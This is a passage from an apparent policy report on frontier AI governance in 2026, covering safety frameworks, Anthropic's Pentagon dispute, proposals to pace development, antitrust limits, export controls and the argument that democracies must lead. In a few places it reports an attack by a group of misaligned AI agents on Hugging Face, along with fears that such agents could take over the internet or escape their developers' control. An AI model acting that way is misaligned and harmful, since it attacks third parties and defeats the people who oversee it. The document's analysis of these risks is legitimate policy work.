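Anthropic's founding strategy depends on that missing advantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a "Race to the Top" and sets out roughly this argument:

1. A company at the frontier can show that a precaution is compatible with commercial success.
2. Competitors then adopt the precaution, because they want the same staff and customers.
3. Publishing safety research and risk analyses also helps other companies and improves public oversight.
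4. The industry therefore becomes safer than it would have been without that company.

He gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

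Safety frameworks are the best evidence for the argument. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind was third, in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies when version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was current. The frameworks also served as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI, so one company's voluntary practice became partly compulsory.

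Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. METR had introduced the idea earlier in 2023. Governments also pressed for frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they persuaded sixteen companies to promise one. Politicians may have contributed more to the spread than customers and recruits did.

Companies have also weakened their frameworks, and the weaker terms spread much as the frameworks did. Anthropic added its footnote about careless competitors in October 2024. Google DeepMind added similar language in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. A year later, Anthropic gave up the underlying promise. The companies all faced the same problem and may have reached the same idea separately, but the order of events fits copying at least as well here as it does for the frameworks themselves.

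Smaller changes also loosened the companies' commitments. Anthropic's list of revisions shows that in 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had left too little time to improve the tests. In 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, and excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what one security standard had to prevent. Fortune reported that OpenAI's April 2025 update made testing for disinformation voluntary. Some of these changes may have been sensible corrections to rules the companies wrote with little experience. But a race to the top should tighten commitments more than it loosens them, and it has loosened the most demanding one, the promise to stop.

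Mowshowitz (2026) makes a deeper objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the trade might be worthwhile if the "top" is good enough, but he considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". He also doubts the claim about recruitment a little, because candidates who want to please Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices influenced them.

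The conclusion of Amodei's argument can't be tested directly because nobody can observe an industry without Anthropic. The record does suggest that competitors copy precautions that do little harm to their position, such as publishing a framework or hiring a testing team. A company that delays a model may lose its position, and by the autumn of 2026 no company had copied another's promise to delay one.

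### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause is a rare case of a developer taking a visible loss to keep a restriction. The direct loss was small because the award was worth at most $200 million, which the company could replace.

The penalties threatened much more. In declarations filed in court in March 2026, Anthropic's executives wrote that hundreds of millions of dollars of expected revenue for the year were at risk, and that the total could reach billions if customers took the boycott literally. They said two financial firms would not close deals worth about $80 million combined unless the firms could cancel at any time. The company made these forecasts while asking a judge for urgent help, so it had a strong reason to include the worst cases.

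The worst cases did not happen. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the Pentagon award equals a little more than one day's revenue. Judge Lin's injunction helped by lifting the boycott within a month. The refusal also brought publicity, and Claude's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart the day after Hegseth's deadline.

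Anthropic's growth does not show that the refusal paid for itself. Demand for AI agents was rising so fast that the company would have grown enormously anyway, and its revenue might have been even higher without the dispute. Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but the slowdown came months after the boycott ended, so it is weak evidence of a delayed cost. The figures show that a fast-growing company with mostly private customers could afford to refuse. A company that depended on the government might not have survived the same week.

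Rivals only partly matched the refusal. OpenAI adopted similar red lines but accepted the lawful-use term, and other companies then also supplied the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic released version 3 of its safety policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. That week it gave up a promise to pause because competitors would not match it, but kept two contract restrictions even though competitors might take the business. The Pentagon probably did not cause the change in safety policy, since Anthropic had already set at least one of the new goals by 19 February and attributed the rewrite to competition among developers. The two decisions are also less inconsistent than they look, because refusing two uses of a finished model risked losing one customer, while pausing development would have risked losing Anthropic's place at the frontier and its other customers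 as a result.

### What leaders have said about slowing down

Early in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. In Davos that January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought he would. This is the typical position among leaders who have spoken about a pause, and it is easy to hold because it requires no action until everyone else agrees.

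In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together, Quartz (2026) reported. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. OpenAI argued for a different approach in a report that week, writing that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted Anthropic's sincerity and told Scientific American that he thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

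In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group could take over the entire internet. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He argued that with today's models, researchers could use the extra time well.

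His plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what others did, and made the other two depend on coordination.

Altman responded to Amodei's call to slow AI development by saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Musk also supported the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). However, he signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and launched xAI that July, so his support is a poor guide to what his company will do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) noted that putting the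 agreement into practice would be harder.

The White House did not take up the idea. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which limits how fast a company may go.

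On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had slowed down a little on its own. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. If it trained four such models a year, it would go eight weeks a year without using its newest model for this research, though it could keep using the previous one.

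Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it would be nearly half of a three-month lead. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The delay is modest, but it is more than version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy required, and it counts against the view that the company would never slow down alone. In October the company said it would publish a policy proposal on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

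### Verification

A company that slows down because its rivals have promised to do the same needs to know whether they are keeping the promise. Some of this is visible from outside. A large data centre is hard to hide, and customers notice when a new model appears. But the same chips can train a new model or serve an old one, and a company can improve its models through better methods without using more chips. Outsiders know about Anthropic's six-week delay only because Amodei announced it.

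Clark and Favaro used arms control as a loose model, citing the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch their destruction, but an AI developer's progress consists largely of code and ideas, which are much easier to copy and conceal than missiles.

Amodei treats evaluators inside the companies as the key to checking any promise about pace. They would see training processes as well as finished models, report incidents, and check that the company kept its commitments. He compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have a legal right to access, however, while a company can withdraw the access of an evaluator it has invited. By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This lets competitors check on Anthropic, which can't check on them until they do the same.

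In the race model, more information about capabilities makes everyone less safe, which is a reason to limit what evaluators share. Evaluators could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed limit or met a safety standard without revealing how capable its next AI system was.

### Competition law

American law allows any company to slow down by itself, but competitors who agree to slow down together risk violating antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products resembles one a cartel would make. A good motive may not be a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided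 in favour of competition.

Much joint safety work is still lawful. Competing developers can usually share research on preventing misuse, or help write a common test for dangerous biological knowledge and each decide how to apply it. They can also lobby Congress together for a law that would slow them all. The antitrust risk rises sharply if they agree not to train larger models before a set date. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate than the public debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that specialists were still debating in November whether a coordinated delay counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

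Developers that publicly support a joint slowdown risk being sued. By 21 September, nine days after Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call, a plaintiff had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. The suit alleges that they coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Neither public agreement that everyone should slow down nor similar behaviour by competitors is enough by itself to prove a deal. But the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to stop its executives from discussing release dates with rivals, even for safety reasons.

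The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

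The critics are right that a slowdown could benefit the companies that organise it. If the leaders all delay their next models, they save money on training and can keep charging for the current ones. That is a good reason to refuse a broad antitrust exemption, but a weaker reason to refuse a narrow one that requires officials to approve each agreement in advance and attend the meetings. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already offers something similar by protecting companies from antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let firms coordinate medical supplies. Congress designed it mainly to increase production, so it is not well suited to a slowdown. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would not need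 an exemption, because developers would not have to make agreements with each other.

### Duties to investors

American courts rarely second-guess a board's honest business decisions, although executives sometimes give the impression that the law obliges them to maximise profit. A board that delayed a model to avoid a disaster could easily argue that the disaster would have harmed shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI have even more freedom as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In Delaware, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce that balance.

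The need for capital creates the stronger pressure. Frontier developers spend heavily on chips long before a model earns anything, so they depend on investors who expect growth. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell, which makes the next funding round more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares. Shareholders in an ordinary company can also replace the directors. Anthropic's trust partly protects it from that, but not from a falling share price.

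Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks later. Listing also gives a company a new reason to be careful about what it promises. If it tells the public that it will pause at a certain threshold and then does not, shareholders may sue it for misleading them. That could make executives take a firm safety commitment more seriously once they have made it, but their lawyers will probably advise them to write "we would strongly consider" instead of "we will".

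## The argument that democracies must stay ahead in AI

Leaders of American AI companies often say that they cannot slow down much because China would overtake them. Several also give this as a reason to supply the Pentagon. Both claims depend on an argument with four premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring great military and economic power.
2. If developers in democracies slow down, authoritarian states will take the lead.
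3. Democracies can spend part of a lead on making AI safer.
4. Democratic governments will use the power within the law.

If all four are true, democracies should stay ahead, and developers in those countries should help them.

### Versions of the argument

Amodei has developed the argument furthest. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined, until its rivals decided to stop competing. His aims were more modest by January 2026, when he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that depriving autocracies of chips for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to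 "comfortably beat the autocracies".

Altman wrote in a July 2024 Washington Post article that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian states would, and that "there is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He warned that authoritarian states with a lead would force American companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons (reprinted in OODA Loop, 2024). He called for better security, many more data centres, rules on exports and investment, and new international norms, but did not suggest that those in the lead should slow down.

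Hassabis and Manyika made the argument most briefly in February 2025, when Google dropped its exclusion of weapons. They wrote that democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, but did not explain what would happen if democracies fell behind. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, described what the argument requires of developers when he told a Senate committee that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first" (Chhabra, 2025). That is a narrower loyalty than one to democracies in general, and the difference might matter to people in other democracies, such as Canada or Denmark.

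Amodei's version of the argument can justify slowing down once democracies are ahead, whereas Altman's and Google's give a reason to lead but none to slow down afterwards.

### What a lead is worth

Amodei expects AI to soon resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working on weapons, intelligence and science. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that a country with such AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

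Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "a lead in AI" could mean many things. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, factories and engineers. He argues that a lead matters only if it gives a country a specific advantage that the other side cannot counter. Drones are a good example, because Amodei often mentions them. A better model may help design and steer a drone, but somebody still has to build it, and China makes most of the world's small drones.

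Codebreaking supports Amodei's argument better. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used ciphers could let one state read another's secrets, which would require computers rather than factories. So the first premise is already plausible for cyber operations, though less certain for conquest.

Amodei answers two common objections to his fear of conquest. Some people expect nuclear weapons to deter an attacker whatever its AI can do, but he replies that powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Others expect defences to improve along with attacks, but he thinks only a country with comparable AI could build good enough defences. Both replies are speculative, and he admits this about the first.

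The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins the whole contest. Whether that belief is correct depends mostly on whether AI can speed up its own development. If each generation of AI helps build the next, a country six months ahead may extend its lead, but if progress stays steady, its rival will have the same abilities six months later.

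### How long the lead is

The American lead is much shorter than three years. In November 2026, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who studies China's technology industry, estimated that the lead was six to nine months and that the United States had about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Others were more impressed by China's progress. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, reported that Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that summer, Sebastian Mallaby noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

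These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap may be larger. Outsiders know even less about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous level of capability in January 2028 and Chinese developers eight months later, in September. If the Americans delay by six months, they still get there first, in July. If they delay by a year, they get there in January 2029, four months after the Chinese. Each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month, as long as the Chinese developers' pace doesn't change.

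Chinese companies might not keep to a slowdown. But they learn from published American research, and American companies accuse some of them of training on the output of American models. To the extent that they rely on American work, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. A theft could erase the lead overnight, so security matters at least as much as speed for keeping it.

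Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks even the kind of slowdown Amodei now proposes is too risky. According to Bauschard, Amodei answers that democracies should slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The rule is coherent, but it requires companies to know how far ahead they are, and an error of a few months could use up the lead.

### Whether China is racing

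Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of an AI race helps create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that describing AI as a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation look naive. By the time he wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), American executives and officials were declaring a race with China to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He found little evidence that China's government had made superintelligence a national goal. It had concentrated on using AI in industry and public services. But if Beijing keeps hearing that America intends to win a decisive advantage, it may start racing too.

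Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft similarly warned in June 2024 that treating AI as a new Cold War would become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Elon Musk said in 2023, after meeting Chinese officials, that China was interested in cooperating on AI rules. Mark Zuckerberg accepted the rivalry as a given, but argued in 2024 that American companies should release their models openly, since China would probably steal closed ones anyway.

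Ó hÉigeartaigh's description fits China's government better than its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for artificial general intelligence and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The companies may have set these goals partly because their American rivals did, but they are now working towards them.

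However, the second premise requires only that Chinese developers would carry on if American ones slowed down, and they have ordinary commercial reasons to do so even if there is no race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is more relevant to whether China would agree to slow down too. A government that never meant to race might lose little by agreeing not to, provided it did not think the offer was a trick.

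### What Chinese developers and officials say

Chinese developers have made safety promises like those of their American competitors. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Zhipu AI joined other companies in promising safety frameworks. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, committed to testing their models for dangers and being more open about them. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks. Like the American frameworks, it covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

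Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, was more pessimistic than most executives. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he said he was positive about AI but negative about its effect on society. He expected AI to take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and thought technology companies should warn the public.

It is hard to tell how much effect these promises have had. The Future of Life Institute gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades in its July 2025 safety index. The institute cautioned that its questions suited companies that regulate themselves, while Chinese companies must also follow binding state rules. But those rules serve political control as well as safety. A 2023 regulation, for example, requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

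Chinese leaders have spoken repeatedly about the dangers of AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that needs good brakes before anyone presses the accelerator. In April, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In July, Premier Li Qiang said AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

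These statements are easy to make, and they suit a country that is behind. Li's complaint about exclusivity does too, since he wants American chip controls lifted. But American statements are open to a similar suspicion. Fudan University (2026) observed that Anthropic called for a joint slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares, and that outsiders connected the two. On the American side, Karpf (2026) similarly points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

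A Chinese official has a further reason for distrust, because Amodei would combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls, which could look like an attempt to freeze the ranking while America is first. After he proposed this in September, Sputnik International's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reported that critics called the curbs "hostile" and "groundless". Sputnik belongs to the Russian state and has little interest in good relations between China and America, but the objection is easy to understand. Amodei could correctly reply that China would lose nothing by helping to prevent accidents, which would hurt everyone, but that does not explain why China should also accept permanent second place.

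### Whether anyone has spent the lead

The best example so far of a direct benefit from being ahead came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, which cost it some sales. Because no competitor had an equally good hacking model, defenders could fix some software flaws before attackers had the same help.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is about 15% to 23% of Wang's estimate of the national lead. The delay probably did not reduce that lead, because the most advanced American developer determines how far ahead the country is. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI or Google does not, the United States stays as far ahead of China as before. The delay produces one more carefully built model but does not slow the frontier. American developers can give up some of the national lead for more careful development only by acting together. This raises the antitrust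 problem, as well as the risk in the race model that a leader who slows down may let a careless follower win.

Most of the evidence points to faster progress. A group that tracks the industry found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In January, Amodei had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable" and hoped for a "slight moderation", but by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

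In the plan he published that month, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Wang's figures, American developers who took an extra year would reach them three to six months after Chinese developers. Amodei's plan therefore requires either a longer lead, which he hopes chip controls will provide, or a slowdown in China too.

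Tegmark thinks the entente strategy is "fundamentally flawed" whatever one's politics. He argues that developers are closer to building superhuman AI than to controlling it, so the side that wins the race will lose control of what it builds. Amodei denies that this outcome is inevitable or even probable. Their disagreement matters more for the third premise than any estimate of how far China is behind. The present lead is valuable if the control problem needs six more months of work, but winning by six months does little good if it needs ten more years.

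### Why a large lead may invite sabotage

The obvious way to get more time is to get further ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this would be dangerous in itself. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI and now leads Meta's work on superintelligence. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

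1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would suffer.
2. Its rivals would therefore see any serious attempt at sole control as a threat to their survival.
3. They can sabotage the attempt, first by spying and covert damage to training runs, then by open cyberattacks, and in the last resort by bombing data centres.
4. Each state that expects this will hold back.

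"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a deterrence regime it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper still recommends that the United States compete, especially in making its own chips, and keep AI away from terrorists, but it opposes a secret national project to win outright.

Schmidt had also co-written *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which urged America and its allies to secure an advantage in frontier AI. The two positions are compatible as long as "advantage" means something well short of dominance, but nobody knows where China would draw that line. Bauschard cites a report from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or American interests if they thought an American breakthrough was near.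 They might also respond to a comfortable American lead by acting while they still could.

Critics, including Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND in 2025, have doubted the analogy with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur would have to act beforehand, on a guess about how far along its rival was. The decisive progress might come from new methods that outsiders can't detect, and the data centre that trains a dangerous model may also run ordinary chatbots. The effects of sabotage may not last long either, since developers can keep copies of a model's weights in several places.

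Defenders of the theory can answer that deterrence doesn't need perfect spies or permanent damage. A state may hold back if it thinks there is a fair chance of losing a huge investment. But uncertainty could also start a needless war if a government misjudged its rival's progress and bombed a commercial data centre. The theory is more convincing as a warning about what a bid for dominance might provoke than as a plan for keeping the peace. Read that way, it gives democracies a reason to keep their lead moderate, though they would then have less of a lead to give up for other goals.

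### Limits on the government that leads

Amodei also sees democratic governments as a risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. He observes that AI could let a few people bypass the usual safeguards, which some democracies are already losing.

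His rule is to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". It forbids mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but allows autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions with great caution. In June he also proposed laws that would require autonomous weapons to respond to courts and legislatures, bar police from using them against Americans, and stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk. Anyone facing government action would also have a right to AI as good as the government's.

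So he turns the fourth premise from a prediction into a condition, and argues that democracies should lead provided such limits hold. This is consistent, just as people can want both an army strong enough to defend the country and laws to stop it from taking over.

The problem is that the government can use a more capable model as soon as a company delivers it, while most of Amodei's limits require legislation that Congress has not passed. Anthropic tried to set two of the limits by contract and was excluded as a result, and other developers now provide much the same capability under looser terms. The United States has kept its lead, but the limits that were supposed to make it safe are not in place.

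The case for racing to keep democracies ahead in AI weakens as their own safeguards against abuse weaken. Suppose that a leading authoritarian state would have a 60% chance of using AI to establish lasting tyranny and a leading democracy a 10% chance. If a developer's work makes it 20 percentage points more likely that the democracy leads, it lowers the risk of tyranny by 10 points (20% of the 50-point difference). If the democracy's own chance of abuse rises to 40%, the benefit falls to 4 points. If the extra haste then adds more than 4 points to the risk of a catastrophic accident, the developer would do better to stop helping. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

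Amodei can fairly say that he refuses the two worst uses and helps with the rest, but a developer can't easily control which uses its help supports. The Decoder reports that critics of his January essay pointed to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which helps the immigration agency ICE track migrants. Even if ICE never used Claude, a supplier that makes its partner more capable also helps that partner serve its other customers.

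Bauschard raises a different problem, which is that Amodei treats powerful AI as a tool that obeys whichever state owns it when he writes about China, but warns elsewhere that developers may lose control of it. Amodei does cover both dangers, and he wrote in September that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were trying to prevent, but an American model that escaped its developers' control would be no safer for having been built in a democracy.

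Altman has also become warier of concentrated power, at least in public. In 2024 he argued that the only alternative to American leadership was authoritarian leadership. In February 2026 he warned against leaving advanced AI to a single company or country, according to Business Today (2026). A coalition that shared its technology widely might be consistent with both statements.

### Proposals for international bodies

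Several of the people competing to build advanced AI have asked for institutions that would stand above the competition.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would belong |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, 2023 | Inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment | Every country with such projects |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Run joint research, monitor dangerous projects and let many countries decide how to use AI | As many countries as possible |
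| Li Qiang, 2025 | Coordinate rules and help poorer countries to develop AI | Any country, with headquarters probably in Shanghai |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Share chips and safety rules among members and deny chips to adversaries | Democracies first, then others that meet their standards |

Hassabis's research body would resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, and his monitoring body the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Altman and his colleagues also used the IAEA as their model. These plans are compatible with Hassabis's view that democracies should lead, since a leading country has more influence over new institutions. But companies such as Google would have to give a joint laboratory their best work, and Google has kept competing.

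The IAEA also has limits as a model for AI oversight. Its inspectors look for nuclear material, which is scarce and hard to hide, and an AI agency might look for advanced chips in the same way. But under the treaty the IAEA enforces, the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons programmes to inspection. If an AI agency worked on the same terms, the United States and China might be exempt.

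Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies and hopes the whole world might eventually join. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research body in Japan, replied that coordination among democracies is only a beginning. It wants a body with wider legitimacy to work alongside the United Nations, certifying the most dangerous systems and restricting them where necessary. It argues that people everywhere face the risks and should help write the rules. That arrangement is fairer but slower, and a rule about AI agents that hack other companies could begin with the few countries able to build such agents.

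Governments have taken only small steps. Before a US–China dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged both sides to discuss loss of control and the pace of development, without expecting a treaty. Around the time of Xi's state visit that month, the White House agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Soon afterwards, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Governments can still use a hotline to tell each other that a runaway program is not an attack, which requires very little trust.

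A joint slowdown would require much more. In January Amodei was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, apart from preventing biological attacks. By December he said that the United States should pause only if China did too, and that the chance of this was "very low" but "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity for such coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Verification methods will take time to develop, so a government that wants the option of a joint slowdown has to start before it knows whether China will agree.

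## Which countries and governments a developer may serve

A developer has to decide which foreign governments, companies and investors to deal with, as well as what its own government may do with its models. The law decides part of this, and the company chooses the rest. An American developer has roughly the following freedom:

| Dealing | What US law requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
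| Sending advanced chips to China, or to a Chinese firm elsewhere | A licence, which the government normally refuses for the best chips | Whether to apply |
| Building a data centre in the Gulf | A licence for the chips | Where to build, and with whom |
| Selling online access to a model | No general licence, though sanctions exclude some customers | Almost everything else |
| Publishing a model's weights | No general licence | Whether to publish, and when |
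| Taking foreign investment | A government review of some stakes | Whose money to take, and on what terms |

### Export controls in late 2026

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. Until January 2026, a company could apply for a licence to sell high-end chips to China but was unlikely to get one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

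The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, rates chips by "total processing performance", roughly their speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers they work with. An H200 scores about 15,800. The bureau now considers applications case by case for chips below 21,000 that also stay under a limit on memory speed. It still presumes that it will refuse anything better. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

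- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders
- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American users
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely

The rule treats the same chip differently depending on where a Chinese company wants to put it. Alibaba could get a case-by-case review for H200s in Hangzhou, but would face a presumption of refusal for H200s in Malaysia. On 31 May the bureau reminded exporters that since November 2023 they had needed licences to supply Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*). Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether Chinese companies had been getting high-end chips through operations in countries like Malaysia.

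Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on processors in foreign data centres, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* describes. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese developer might still rent 700 H200s in each of many unlinked data centres. It could serve customers that way, but it would struggle to train a frontier model, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly.

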